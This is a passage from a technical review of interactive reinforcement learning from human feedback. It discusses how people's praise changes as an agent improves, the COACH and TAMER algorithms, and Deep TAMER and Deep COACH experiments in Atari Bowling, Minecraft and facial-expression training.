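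Each participant watched three runs and rated every step with a slider from −50 to 50. The labels ranged from a mild electric shock through "Do Nothing" at zero to treats. In the first two runs, the dog behaved as the researchers had described it. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, so all the participants rated the same step to the left. The ratings had no effect on the dog because the researchers had programmed its movements in advance.

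| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating of the step | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The ratings after bad behaviour differed significantly from those in each of the other groups (p < 0.01), which did not differ significantly from each other. Wang, one of the researchers, adds in a 2020 thesis, *Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Human Language and Evaluative Feedback Through Task Decomposition*, that they assigned participants to the groups at random. Neither account gives the number of participants, but the reported means, standard deviations and test results suggest roughly 15 to 20 people per group.

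This is better evidence of changing standards than the decline in feedback seen in earlier studies, because tiredness might make a trainer respond less but would not turn disapproval into praise.

However, the researchers had labelled the dogs before training began, which may have encouraged people to grade the step against the label. People also tend to rate something average more highly after seeing something bad, whether or not they are thinking about what the dog has learned. The cause of the ratings may not matter much for an algorithm that has to use them. A more important limitation is that the experiment covers a single step in one small task.

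### Rewards as messages

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports another series of experiments, on what people expect a learner to do with a reward. It distinguishes two possibilities. A teacher might use rewards as incentives, expecting the learner to collect as many as possible, or as messages about which actions are correct, expecting the learner to work out what the teacher wants.

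To tell these apart, the researchers looked for positive circuits. A teacher who expects the learner to collect rewards should avoid creating them. In a garden of nine squares, a dog had to follow a path to a house without stepping on the flowerbeds. Thirty-nine people each rated 24 single moves, each made by a different dog, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The researchers then added up the ratings for a six-move loop that follows the path and returns to the start through the garden. The total averaged +1.20. They also asked participants which combinations of scolding and praise a dog would prefer to no feedback at all. Of the 39 participants, 36 had rewarded at least one loop that, by their own answers, a dog would find worthwhile.

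About two-fifths of the participants praised correct moves and punished incorrect ones. Another two-fifths praised any move onto the path, even in the wrong direction, so a reward-seeking dog could have earned praise by walking back and forth. The researchers suggest that these people may have been teaching "stay on the path" first or assuming the dog would understand that all path squares were alike.

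In the last set of experiments, 540 people trained virtual dogs or children that learned from their feedback. Some of these learners tried to maximise reward, while others treated each signal as evidence of the correct action, much as SABL does. People taught all of them to stay on the path, but generally only the learners that treated feedback as evidence learned to finish the task. The rest kept repeating loops that earned them reward. Simulations showed that a teacher could have prevented this by rewarding only arrival at the house and punishing detours, but people showed no sign of reducing their rewards when a learner exploited them. The learners that were better at maximising reward were harder to train.

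These results are strong evidence against treating live reward as something to accumulate, but they do not favour COACH over TAMER or SABL. The successful learners were designed on the assumption that a signal's meaning does not depend on the learner's past behaviour, and people trained them without difficulty.

### Praise that fades as the agent improves

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that live reward resembles the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than the agent's usual behaviour. They point out that professional trainers learn to give such feedback. Trainers praise a behaviour less as it becomes routine and praise larger improvements more. They also reward an imperfect action while it is an improvement, but punish it once the agent has improved.

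The dog's first step shows how the advantage produces all of this. It can go right onto the green, left to begin the detour, or up to begin the shortest route. Suppose these actions have values of 0, 6 and 10, and that the dog's later behaviour doesn't change. If it currently goes right 80% of the time and chooses each of the others 10% of the time, its average is

(0.8 × 0) + (0.1 × 6) + (0.1 × 10) = 1.6,

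so going left has an advantage of 6 − 1.6 = 4.4. The advantages change as the dog learns:

| Current behaviour | Right, onto the green | Left, the detour | Up, the shortest route |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Right 80%, others 10% each | −1.6 | +4.4 | +8.4 |
| Left 80%, others 10% each | −5.8 | +0.2 | +4.2 |
| Up 80%, others 10% each | −8.6 | −2.6 | +1.4 |
| Always up | −10 | −4 | 0 |

Praise for the best action falls from 8.4 to zero as the dog's usual behavior improves. Within each row, a better action gets a higher score. A dog that takes the detour gets praise if it usually does worse, but disapproval if it usually does better.

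The ratings in the virtual-dog experiment fit this pattern only in part. They were positive after bad behaviour and negative after good behaviour, as the advantage predicts. But a dog that always takes the detour should get zero for taking it again, and the participants who saw this dog gave the lowest average rating, −18.3. Perhaps they were annoyed that two rounds of feedback had changed nothing. They may also have been comparing the dog with what they thought it should have learned by then.

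The garden experiments support the same conclusion. Ho and colleagues had 41 people train one dog that gradually improved and then followed the path perfectly for seven days in a row. By then, the advantage of each correct step should have been about zero. Rewards for steps along the path fell, but on the following day they were still an estimated 0.43, close to the 0.5 that counted as ordinary praise.

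Loops give a further check, because if an agent's policy stays fixed and future rewards are not discounted, the advantages around any loop add up to the task's own reward for completing it. Any value gained along the way is lost by the time the agent returns to its starting point. A loop through the flowerbeds should therefore total zero or less. But when 37 people trained a dog that had behaved perfectly for only two days, their ratings for the six-move loop totalled +0.67. After seven perfect days, the total was +0.19, which was not significantly different from zero.

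As the agent improves, people's feedback moves in the same direction as the advantage, but more slowly and with a bias towards praise. Arumugam and colleagues, who later extended COACH, write that human feedback can be treated as an unbiased estimate of the advantage. That is a reasonable assumption to try, but it goes beyond what these experiments found. Wang is more cautious and describes real feedback as richer than the advantage and sometimes unpredictable.

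### Putting the trainer in place of the critic

COACH is an actor-critic method, like the controller that Pilarski and colleagues used for a prosthetic arm. The critic in such a method estimates how much better or worse things went than expected, and this estimate is, on average, the advantage. If the trainer's signal already expresses the advantage, the program doesn't need a critic.

The update comes from a standard result about policies with adjustable parameters, written θ. Let π(s, a) be the probability of choosing action a in state s, and let ∇π(s, a) be the change in θ that raises this probability fastest. To increase the total reward the agent can expect, θ should move in the direction

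Σ d(s) ∇π(s, a) Q(s, a), summed over all states and actions,

where d(s) measures how often the agent visits state s and Q(s, a) is the value of the action. This makes valuable actions more likely, with most weight on the states the agent visits most.

A program cannot calculate this sum without knowing every value, but it can approximate it from experience. The agent already visits states in proportion to d(s) and chooses actions in proportion to π(s, a). Dividing each adjustment by π(s, a) keeps common actions from counting more merely because the agent tries them more often. COACH's update after each action is therefore

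Δθ = α × ∇π(s, a) × f / π(s, a),

where α is the step size and f is the trainer's signal.

The signal can represent either the value Q or the advantage. Since the action probabilities in a state always add up to 1, making one action more likely makes others less likely by the same total amount. Any quantity that is equal for all actions in a state therefore cancels out on average, including the state's value, which is the difference between Q and the advantage. So a trainer who adds the same amount of praise to every action in a state does no lasting harm, although it makes learning less steady.

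The dog that goes right 80% of the time, left 10% and up 10% might store a preference for each action and make each action's probability proportional to e raised to its preference, a rule called softmax. If the dog goes left and the trainer sends +1, a step size of 1 raises the preference for left by 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 and lowers the preferences for right and up by their probabilities, 0.8 and 0.1. The dog then goes left about 35% of the time, right 52% and up 13%. A signal of zero would have left these probabilities unchanged.

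MacGlashan and colleagues show that COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small adjustment can improve. The proof requires the trainer's signal to equal, on average, the action's value or its advantage under the current policy. They acknowledge that a trainer would have to look inside the agent to give this signal exactly, and in practice can only estimate the policy by watching the agent.

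People do seem able to judge overall competence. In the eight-day version of the garden experiment, participants' daily ratings of the dog's ability correlated at 0.95 with the probability that it would act correctly. How accurately they rated its improvement is less clear. The 2019 article gives a correlation of 0.44, but *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015), an earlier report of the same experiment, gives 0.85. These correlations don't show that people can estimate how likely the agent is to take each action in each state, or express an action's advantage as a number, so the proof describes what an ideal trainer could achieve and doesn't guarantee the same result with a real one.

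### Adapting COACH to a fast robot

The basic update assumes that the trainer scores every action right after it happens. MacGlashan and colleagues designed Real-time COACH for robots that act many times a second. Like TAMER, it adds up presses that arrive together, and it assumes a fixed delay of d steps between an action and the trainer's feedback on it.

It also keeps eligibility traces, which spread each signal over several recent actions. At each step t, the program takes the action from d steps earlier and updates each trace by

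e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

then adjusts the policy by

θ ← θ + α × f × e.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how fast a trace fades. When λ is 0, the signal affects only one action. The program keeps several traces with different values of λ, and the trainer chooses among them, for example by pressing different buttons.

On the researchers' robot, button presses worth +1 and −1 used a trace with λ at 0.95. Each step lasted 33 milliseconds, so an action's weight halved after about 13.5 steps, or 0.45 seconds. A button worth +4 used a trace with λ at 0.9999, so an action's weight took nearly four minutes to halve and was still at 83% after one minute. This let the trainer reward a long sequence at once, but mistakes in the sequence also got nearly full credit.

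Wang reports that more than one trace is useful because some enthusiastic trainers in pilot sessions gave feedback so often that learning became unstable. This can happen when each signal shows only whether an action was better or worse than usual, not by how much, and the trace then spreads that signal over many earlier actions. A short trace suits someone who responds to nearly every action, while a long one suits an occasional judgement on a whole performance.

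### Three kinds of simulated feedback

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with Q-learning and TAMER on an 8-by-5 grid. The agent had to travel from one corner to another without taking the direct route along the edge, where it would lose a point on each of six squares. Reaching the goal earned five points. The researchers ran every combination of algorithm and feedback 99 times.

| Simulated feedback | Q-learning | TAMER | COACH |
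|---|---|---|---|
| Only the task's own points | Learned fastest | Sometimes failed | Poor without a trace, reasonable with λ at 0.9 |
| The same points, plus 1 for each correct step | Went round in loops | Slightly better than COACH | Good |
| The true advantage | Still failing after 100 attempts in 14% of runs | Never improved in 29% of runs | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for. Only COACH handled all three kinds, though it needed an eligibility trace for the first. This matters because a designer can't know in advance how a particular person will give feedback.

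The test in the last row nevertheless favoured COACH. The simulated trainer calculated the exact advantage from the agent's own probabilities, which no person could do. The test also used a simplified version of TAMER. Its published update adds a fraction of each signal to a running total, whereas Knox and Stone's program moves a prediction towards the latest signal. The simplified version also acted at random a fifth of the time, though Knox and Stone had switched random exploration off. The failures in 29% of runs may therefore not reflect how their original program would have done.

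Wang also varied how often the simulated trainer gave advantage feedback. COACH did about equally well whenever it received feedback on at least 30% of steps, while TAMER did not settle on a good policy below 60%. Real trainers often stay silent, so this could be a practical advantage for COACH if their feedback resembles the simulated trainer's.

### Five behaviours on a TurtleBot

For the test on a physical robot, the researchers used a TurtleBot, a small wheeled base with a camera. It could move forward or backward, turn either way or stay still. It detected only a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top, and the trainer, one of the paper's authors, gave feedback with a Nintendo Wii controller. COACH learned all five behaviours, each in less than two minutes:

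- Push–pull: approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near.
- Hide: back away from the ball when it is near and turn away when it is far.
- Ball following: go to the ball.
- Alternate: travel back and forth between the ball and the cylinder.
- Cylinder navigation: go to the cylinder.

The trainer taught the first three behaviors directly. To teach the robot to alternate between the ball and the cylinder, they showed it the ball alone and trained it to approach the ball and turn away once it got close. They did the same with the cylinder alone. When they put out both objects, the robot turned away from one, saw the other and went to it, and so kept moving between them.

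To teach the robot to go to the cylinder, the trainer borrowed luring from animal training. A clicker trainer uses food to lead a dog into position, aiming for the dog to learn the movement and stop depending on the food. The robot had already learned to follow the ball, so the trainer used the ball to lead it to the cylinder, then pressed the +4 button. The long trace credited the whole approach, including turning to face the cylinder, driving towards it and stopping. Afterwards the robot went to the cylinder with no ball in sight.

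TAMER learned the first three behaviours but neither of the last two. It kept forgetting what it had learned, so the trainer had to repeat earlier feedback. After learning about the cylinder, it forgot part of what it had learned about the ball and drifted off course when it should have returned to the ball.

To show why, the researchers constructed an example in which the robot was supposed to stay still whenever it could see the ball and drive forward when it could see only the cylinder. They first taught it to stay near the ball with many rapid presses, which the program added up into large rewards, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed still, but after they approved with a single press, it drove forward.

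The single press gave far less reward than TAMER had learned to predict for staying, so its prediction for staying fell below its prediction for driving forward. In COACH, any positive signal for staying makes staying more likely.

MacGlashan and colleagues attribute the fault to TAMER not treating zero as special. Knox and Stone's program does treat zero as special in one way, since it skips its update when the trainer is silent. But it does not treat zero as the border between praise and blame, so praise can still count against an action when there is less of it than before.

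The robot study shows that COACH can work on a fast machine with a noisy camera, but it is less useful as a comparison with TAMER. The trainer deliberately used fading and graded praise, the style COACH was built for, and the researchers describe their results as qualitative and report no scores. Part of the difference also came from TAMER's shorter credit window rather than from how the algorithms interpret praise. TAMER could credit only actions from the previous 0.2 to 0.8 seconds, so it could not have learned from a reward at the end of a long lure. A fairer comparison would have given the TAMER robot its own long-window button.

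The convergence proof does not cover this version of COACH either, because the program on the robot did not follow the gradient of the policy. It changed the action preferences directly because this taught responses more quickly. It still worked, which suggests that its success doesn't depend on meeting the conditions of the proof.

### What TAMER's supporters could reply

A defender of TAMER could point out that the constructed example needed an inconsistent trainer. Many rapid presses followed by one press will mislead any program that treats the number of presses as the size of the reward. A trainer could press once for each good action, or the program could ignore the number of presses, as SABL does. TAMER also only needs to rank the actions correctly, and the ranking stays the same if the trainer's praise for every action fades at the same rate.

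But trainers who teach one behaviour at a time will not reduce their praise for each behaviour at the same rate. They praise the ball less while they are still enthusiastic about the cylinder, and TAMER then learns to prefer the newer action. Asking for one press per action would also remove the graded praise that people seem inclined to give.

TAMER has worked well with real trainers, even though it assumes that their feedback doesn't depend on how the agent already behaves. It learned five behaviours on the robot Nexi, and dozens of newcomers successfully trained TAMER agents in Tetris and Mountain Car. The people in the garden experiments also succeeded with learners that made the same assumption. In a short session, a trainer's standards may not change enough to matter much, or a little extra feedback may correct any errors that result. The case for COACH is strongest when training goes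 on for a long time, or when one lesson builds on another.

Research on how people respond to praise supports the idea that its meaning depends on the learner's ability. Ho and colleagues describe earlier experiments by Meyer and others in which students took praise as a bad sign, and criticism as a good one, if they thought the teacher knew how able they were. Praise for an easy success implies low expectations. In *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021) found that people expect a harmless punishment with a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. This supports the view that feedback is communication, but the study did not test whether feedback changes with the learner's behaviour.

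Some later researchers accept policy dependence as a general property of human feedback. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it among the influences designers should consider, and suggests detecting it by measuring feedback values throughout training. It adds that comparisons between behaviours depend less on context than absolute scores do. One way to act on this is to turn live reward into such comparisons, as Pref-GUIDE does.

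A designer could also use COACH's main idea without its algorithm. For example, a TAMER program could keep a running average of the trainer's recent signals in similar situations and interpret each new signal relative to that average. But the average would fall as praise faded, and the program would then have to infer whether the trainer had become stricter or the agent had become worse. COACH avoids this problem because it never stores a score for an action, but it also has no record of past praise to learn from again.

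## Learning from pixels with Deep TAMER and Deep COACH, 2017 to 2020

Until 2017, a designer usually chose what a TAMER or COACH agent could observe: two numbers in Mountain Car, 22 features of the board in Tetris, patches of colour on the TurtleBot. Someone who wants to train an agent on a new game may not know which features to supply. They could give the agent the whole screen instead, but two consecutive greyscale images from the Atari game Bowling, each 160 by 160 pixels, contain 51,200 numbers. A linear model needs a weight for each combination of pixel and action, so with Bowling's four actions it would have to learn more than 200,000 weights from the roughly 1,000 signals a trainer gives in 15 minutes.

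Even with far more signals than that, a linear model would struggle. It adds up each pixel's contribution separately, so it can't represent a rule that depends on a combination of pixels, such as steering the ball one way only if it is both high in the lane and close to the pins. Deep neural networks can represent such rules because they pass the image through several layers of simple adjustable units. But the networks that learned Atari games from the score alone needed tens of millions of frames.

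Warnell and colleagues built Deep TAMER, and Arumugam and colleagues built Deep COACH, to address this problem in similar ways. Each group included one of the inventors of the method it extended. Both programs first learn to summarise images without a trainer, so the trainer's signals only have to adjust a small part of the network.

### Compressing the screen before training starts

Deep TAMER starts with an autoencoder, which consists of two networks that learn together. The encoder, f, reduces the two screen images to 100 numbers, and the decoder, g, tries to reconstruct the images from those numbers. For M examples, learning minimises the average squared error

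(1/M) × Σ ‖s − g(f(s))‖²,

where s is a pair of images. Nobody has to label anything. The researchers collected the examples by running the game with random actions. They then discarded the decoder and froze the encoder's 76,035 parameters, so live reward never changes them.

Only a small network on top of the encoder learns from the trainer. It has two layers of 16 units and one output per action, which predicts the live reward for that action. That gives it about 2,000 parameters, roughly a hundredth of what the linear model would need. When the trainer judges an action, the program corrects only the output for that action, but the other predictions can still shift a little because all the outputs share the layers below.

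During a session, the program repeats these steps:

1. Encode the current images, predict the live reward for each action and take the action with the highest prediction.
2. If the trainer sends a signal, pair it with every step inside the credit window and store the pairs in the replay buffer.
3. Adjust the small network straight away, using the new pairs.
4. Every ten steps, whether or not the trainer has responded, draw several old signals from the buffer at random and adjust the network with their pairs.

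Both kinds of adjustment weight each step's squared error by its credit.

The immediate adjustments let the trainer's latest signal affect the agent's next choice, and the scheduled ones let the agent learn more from earlier signals. At about 20 steps a second, a 15-minute session allows 1,800 scheduled adjustments in addition to about 1,000 immediate ones. Because the buffer keeps everything, the program can reuse a signal from the first minute throughout the session.

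The drawback is that old signals count as much as new ones. Knox and Stone had relied on recent signals to override older ones when a trainer's standards rose. In Deep TAMER, early praise for a mediocre throw keeps raising the prediction for that throw. This may not matter over 15 minutes, but it could over several hours.

### Fifteen minutes of Bowling

In Atari Bowling, the player moves a bowler up or down, releases the ball and can spin it up or down once as it rolls. Scoring follows ten-pin bowling, but with no extra balls after the tenth frame, so the maximum score is 270.

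Warnell and colleagues had nine people train Deep TAMER agents. Each person first played two games and practised giving feedback for ten minutes. The experimenter then reset the agent, and the person trained it for 15 minutes. Nine people also followed the same procedure to train agents with the original linear TAMER.

On average, the Deep TAMER agents outscored their trainers after seven minutes and a professional game tester by the end of the 15-minute session. Six of the nine agents finished with better scores than their trainers, and the other three did about as well. The linear TAMER agents learned nothing useful, and neither did Double DQN or A3C, two deep reinforcement learning algorithms trained on the game's score for the same length of time. Even after days of training, such algorithms scored only 35 to 70.

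Deep TAMER also outperformed the previous best method for Bowling, which had learned from human demonstrations. Warnell and colleagues concluded that live reward has an advantage when a task is hard to perform but easy to judge. The six agents that outplayed their trainers support this conclusion.

A human trainer also has an advantage because the game awards some points late. When a player knocks down all the pins with one ball, the points don't arrive until the end of the next turn, according to *FRESH* (2020), which has people score replayed rather than live behaviour. A program that learns from the score may therefore credit the wrong throw, whereas a trainer can approve as soon as the pins fall.

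The U.S. Army, whose research laboratory employed three of the four researchers, overstated the result by calling it "superhuman performance" in *Researchers develop new tools to train robots*. *FRESH* gives Deep TAMER's average score as about 180, and its figures imply about 154 for the professional. Both are far below the maximum of 270. The trainers had played only two games each, too few to show how well they could have learned to play.

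According to the survey *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* (2021), Deep TAMER did much worse with a gamma delay distribution than with its wide uniform window. The gamma distribution concentrates the credit on the most recent second or so.

### How later programs play Bowling

Programs without a trainer have since done much better. *Agent57* (2020) reports average scores of 251 for Agent57 and 260 for MuZero. *Human-level Atari 200x faster* (2022) reports 262 for MEME and shows how slowly Agent57 learned. *Recurrent Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Have to be Slow* (2025) compares several programs after 200 million frames, and most of the other scores below come from it.

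| Player | Training | Average score |
|---|---|---:|
| Random actions | None | 23 |
| DQN | 200 million frames | 30 |
| Rainbow | 200 million frames | 43 |
| Agent57 | 1 billion frames | 34 |
| Human reference score | Not applicable | 161 |
| Deep TAMER | 15 minutes with a trainer | About 180 |
| Agent57 | 90 billion frames | 240 |
| Dreamer-v3 | 200 million frames | 250 |
| MEME | 200 million frames | 262 |

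The test conditions differed, so small differences in score mean little. But the best programs clearly play better than Deep TAMER agents did after 15 minutes, and deep reinforcement learning no longer fails at Bowling. These programs still need thousands of times as much experience, which is practical in a simulator but not on a physical robot. The scores also don't show how good a Deep TAMER agent would become with a longer session.

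Bowling remains difficult for some recent programs. BTR, a program designed to run on a desktop computer, scored 47 after 200 million frames, and adding a form of memory lowered its score to 31. In *Test-Time Perturbation Learning with Delayed Feedback for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a general-purpose agent called JAT averaged about 22, no better than random play, and the paper's method raised this only to 24.

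### Replaying feedback in COACH

COACH has no human reward model to train, so in Deep COACH Arumugam and colleagues trained the policy directly. The encoder reduces an 84 by 84 pixel colour image to 100 numbers, and two small trainable layers, with at most 30 hidden units, turn these into a probability for each action. As in Deep TAMER, the encoder learns from images collected during random behaviour (10,000 in this case) and then stays frozen.

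The original COACH uses each signal once. To reuse signals, Deep COACH has to store the actions that led up to them, because an eligibility trace spreads each signal over several actions. It stores windows of experience of up to ten steps, each ending with the step it matches to the trainer's signal, allowing for a delay of one step. The signal is +1 or −1. For each step, Deep COACH records the image, the action and the probability p that the policy gave that action at the time.

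After every step of the game, the program draws 16 windows at random. For each window, it starts with an empty trace e and goes through the steps in order, computing

e ← λe + (π(s, a) / p) × ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a),

where π(s, a) is the action's probability under the current policy. It then multiplies the finished trace by the trainer's signal and adjusts the policy by the average over the 16 windows.

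The fraction π(s, a) / p, called an importance ratio, accounts for any change in the policy since the agent took the stored action. If the probability of a left turn was 50% when the agent took it and is now 10%, the ratio is 0.2, so that step counts a fifth as much. If the probability has risen to 80%, the ratio is 1.6.

Arumugam and colleagues set λ to 0.35. If the ratios are all 1, the last step in a window has full weight, the one before it 35% and the one before that 12%. The last three steps then have about 96% of the weight, so the ten-step limit makes little difference. The TurtleBot's trainer rewarded a long sequence with one press, which a trainer could not do with these settings.

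Replay also conflicts with COACH's premise that feedback is a comparison with the agent's current behaviour, because such feedback goes out of date as the agent improves. For example, early praise for a detour stays in the buffer after the agent has learned the shortest route. The importance ratio accounts for the change in how often the agent takes the detour, but not for the change in the trainer's judgement of it. New criticism can outweigh the old praise, but a learner that used each signal only once would need less new criticism.

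### Making the agent respond quickly

Deep COACH always takes the most probable action. Arumugam and colleagues chose this rule for usability, because an agent that picked its actions at random would be hard for a trainer to judge. They accepted that the rule departs from the theory behind the importance ratio, which requires the agent to sample actions according to their probabilities.

But with this rule, a signal can change the policy without any visible effect. Suppose the agent has three actions with probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5%, and the trainer objects to the first. If the program uses softmax to turn stored preferences into probabilities, with a step size of 0.1, the trainer would have to object more than seventy times before the agent chose a different action. If the probabilities were 36%, 33% and 31%, one objection would be enough.

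Deep COACH therefore uses entropy regularisation, which pushes the action probabilities towards being equal. Entropy measures uncertainty and is highest when every action is equally likely. At each step, Deep COACH adds β∇H to the adjustment, where H is the entropy of the policy in the current situation and ∇H is the direction that increases H fastest. The researchers set β to 1.5, which they describe as high.

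This makes the agent easy to redirect, but presumably also makes learned behaviour easier to lose. If the agent favours the right action by only a few percentage points, a few unhelpful updates can change its choice. Late in one test, the agent sometimes returned to an old mistake after a few replay updates, then recovered after a few more. Arumugam and colleagues attribute these lapses to forgetting, which is common in neural networks when new updates overwrite earlier learning, but the narrow margins may also have contributed.

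### Two tasks in Minecraft

Arumugam and colleagues tested Deep COACH in Minecraft, in a room ten squares by ten with a gold block in the middle. The agent could move forward, turn left or turn right. Two of the researchers did all the training. They slowed the game's clock to a fifth of its normal speed to give themselves time to react.

In the first task, the agent started at a random position and had to reach the gold block within 200 steps. The researchers kept a hidden score of 200 points for success minus one point per step. Over five trials, both Deep COACH and Deep TAMER learned within a few attempts to reach the block consistently. Deep TAMER needed many signals before its behaviour changed.

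They also tested the original COACH with a linear policy on the same frozen encoder. It sometimes reached the block, but did not learn to do so from different starting points. Occasionally its policy favored one action so strongly that no amount of feedback could change it.

The second task was to keep walking clockwise around the edge of the room. This is awkward to specify with an ordinary reward, because an agent that earned points at the corners and lost them for crossing the middle could stay in one corner. The researchers measured success by the agent's distance from the centre and its angle around the room. A successful agent should keep a fairly steady distance while its angle changes in a regular cycle.

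Over three runs of 500 steps, Deep COACH learned to go around the edge of the room, except for lapses in which it cut through the middle. Deep TAMER agents also went around the edge but often stopped. They looped between left and right turns when signals overlapped, and in some trials they forgot what they had learned and never recovered. Linear COACH showed little regularity.

Deep COACH learned each Minecraft task in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 feedback signals. These sessions lasted only hundreds of steps, while Deep TAMER's Bowling sessions lasted about 18,000, so the signal counts don't show that Deep COACH was ten times as efficient.

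Early in training, most of the feedback was criticism, unlike in most earlier experiments, where people gave more praise. The feedback declined as the agent improved, and Arumugam and colleagues take this as evidence that the feedback depended on the agent's policy. But a trainer with a fixed standard who mostly criticises will also give less feedback as mistakes become rarer. Towards the end of the patrol task, the trainers almost entirely stopped praising correct behaviour. That fits COACH's view of feedback better, although a satisfied trainer with a fixed standard might also stop.

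### Were the comparisons fair?

The Minecraft comparison favoured Deep COACH in several ways. The trainers had designed Deep COACH, knew which method they were using and presumably knew how to give feedback that suited it. Deep COACH replayed old feedback after every step, while Deep TAMER did so only every ten steps, which may be why Deep TAMER was slower to respond. The researchers chose all the settings by what they call prolonged but informal tuning, and they gave both methods the same learning rate. Deep TAMER's credit window covered up to two seconds, which suits bowling better than a task with frequent turns. To limit carry-over between methods, the researchers left several hours between trials and did a warm-up run before each one. Deep TAMER's repeated forgetting is still a warning about the method, but the experiment can't show whether the way it interprets live reward was to blame.

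In Bowling, Double DQN and A3C had less information than Deep TAMER because they received only a delayed score, while Deep TAMER had help from people who understood bowling. The comparison is a fair test of whether a trainer saves time, but it reveals little about which learning algorithm is better. The choice of game also matters. In one set of results, DQN scores 30 in Bowling but 92 in Breakout, where a human player scores 30. A trainer would have had less to add in a game like Breakout, at least by the end of training.

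Zhang and colleagues, who developed GUIDE, later used a simplified version of Bowling. For each throw, the program chose three numbers (the starting position, when to steer and in which direction) and received its points as soon as the throw ended. Deep TAMER, GUIDE and ordinary reinforcement learning all performed similarly. Zhang and colleagues changed several things at once, but the result suggests that much of Deep TAMER's original advantage came from the standard game's delayed score and the long series of choices within each throw.

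### How much the encoder contributed

The original experiments don't isolate the effect of the frozen encoder. Linear TAMER worked from the raw screen without the encoder, the trainable layers or the replay buffer, and the absence of any of these could explain why it failed. The linear COACH agent had the encoder and still failed, so good image features were not enough by themselves. But it also lacked entropy regularisation, which should prevent a policy from getting stuck on one action, as this agent's did.

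Both tasks also suited an encoder trained on random behaviour. Random play in Bowling shows the bowler, the ball and the pins, and an agent wandering around a single room sees it from most angles. In a game where random play ends at the first obstacle, the encoder would have no examples of what comes after it, and the trainer could not correct this because the encoder is frozen. An autoencoder can also fail to encode small objects, even important ones like the ball, because leaving out a few pixels adds little to its total error.

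The small number of actions also helped. When a trainer objects to one of three actions, only two remain. Bowling has four, and each throw depends on little more than where the bowler stands and how the ball spins. The pins start every frame in the same place, so an agent that learns one good throw can keep repeating it. Controlling several joints of a robot arm at once allows many more mistakes and doesn't fit a network with one output per action.

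### Tests by other researchers

The Minecraft study also tested Deep TAMER independently, with a mixed result. *CREW* (2024), which presents software for experiments with people and agents, reports a larger test and notes that Warnell and colleagues had used one game and nine trainers. In the larger test, 50 people trained a version of Deep TAMER adapted to continuous actions. In five minutes of simplified Bowling, the 15 people with the best scores on a set of cognitive tests trained agents that beat ordinary reinforcement learning by about 10 points on average. In a game of hide-and-seek, the adapted Deep TAMER did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning, and the paper concludes that the method has difficulty with more complex tasks.

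There is less evidence for Deep COACH. *Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* points out that the method's inventors tested it in few environments and did not compare it with ordinary reinforcement learning. They also left tests with people who don't know the algorithm to future work. *FRESH* quotes Deep TAMER's published Bowling score for comparison but does not repeat the experiment, and the later studies of Deep TAMER changed the task, the actions or both. The evidence for the 15-minute Bowling result therefore still comes mainly from the original nine trainers.

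## Reward read from faces and brain signals, 2018 to 2026

Deep TAMER's trainers gave feedback by pressing keys, but they presumably also winced when the bowling ball missed the pins. A program that could read such reactions would let people train an agent just by watching it. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) describes giving continuous deliberate feedback as "very demanding and tiresome". The 2025 study *Evaluating robotic actions* argues that surgeons have little time to label a robot's movements. *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026) points out that methods based on speech or movement can exclude people with speech or motor impairments.

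### DQN-TAMER and the smiling trainer

Signals read from a face are likely to be late, patchy and sometimes wrong. Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, combined two neural networks to cope with them. One is Deep TAMER's human reward model, H. The other, Q, learns action values from environment reward by deep Q-learning. The agent takes the action with the highest

α_q Q(s, a) + α_h H(s, a).

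Both weights start at 1, and α_h shrinks by 0.01% at every step, which halves it in about 7,000 steps. Knox and Stone had found this method, called action biasing, effective. Suppose Q gives north 0.5 and east 0.6, while H gives north 0.8 and east −0.4. At first, north scores higher, at 1.3 to east's 0.2. After 30,000 steps, α_h has fallen to 0.05, and east scores higher, at 0.58 to north's 0.54.

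Most of the evidence comes from a simulated trainer in two small grid games. In the maze game, the trainer sent +1 when the agent moved closer to the goal and −1 otherwise, up to two steps late. The researchers varied how often the trainer responded, and in some tests they switched it off after 30 attempts. Adding its signals to the environment reward helped when they arrived immediately, but when they were delayed, this worked no better than having no trainer. Deep TAMER did poorly when feedback was infrequent and stopped improving once feedback ended. DQN-TAMER did best overall because it could also learn from the environment reward.

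*Towards Interactive Reinforcement Learning with Intrinsic Feedback* questions whether this simulated trainer resembles a person, because people lean towards praise and change their feedback as the agent's behaviour changes. Straight-line progress towards the goal is also a poor guide in a maze, where the route may go around a wall.

Arakawa and colleagues then had a person use facial expressions to train a small robot car in a physical maze. A network sorted the expressions into eight categories. Happiness gave a reward of +1, and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness gave −1. The network got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but the car still learned the maze. The researchers presented this as a video demonstration without scores or a comparison, so it doesn't show how much the facial feedback helped.

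### Learning what reactions mean

The robot car's program treated a happy face as approval. In *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020) instead had a program learn from data what reactions mean. They recorded 17 people, mostly computer science students, watching a bus drive around a grid. The bus earned $6 for each passenger it picked up and lost $1 for hitting a roadblock and $5 for hitting a parked car. The observers' pay rose and fell by these amounts, so they had a reason to care, and the researchers knew what each event was worth to them.

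Software measured the movements of each person's head and facial muscles, and a neural network learned to predict from them which of the three events had occurred. Cui and colleagues describe this as learning a mapping, which an agent can then use to learn, from reactions to a "task statistic", here the reward. The network receives no information about the game, so in principle it can also interpret reactions to other tasks.

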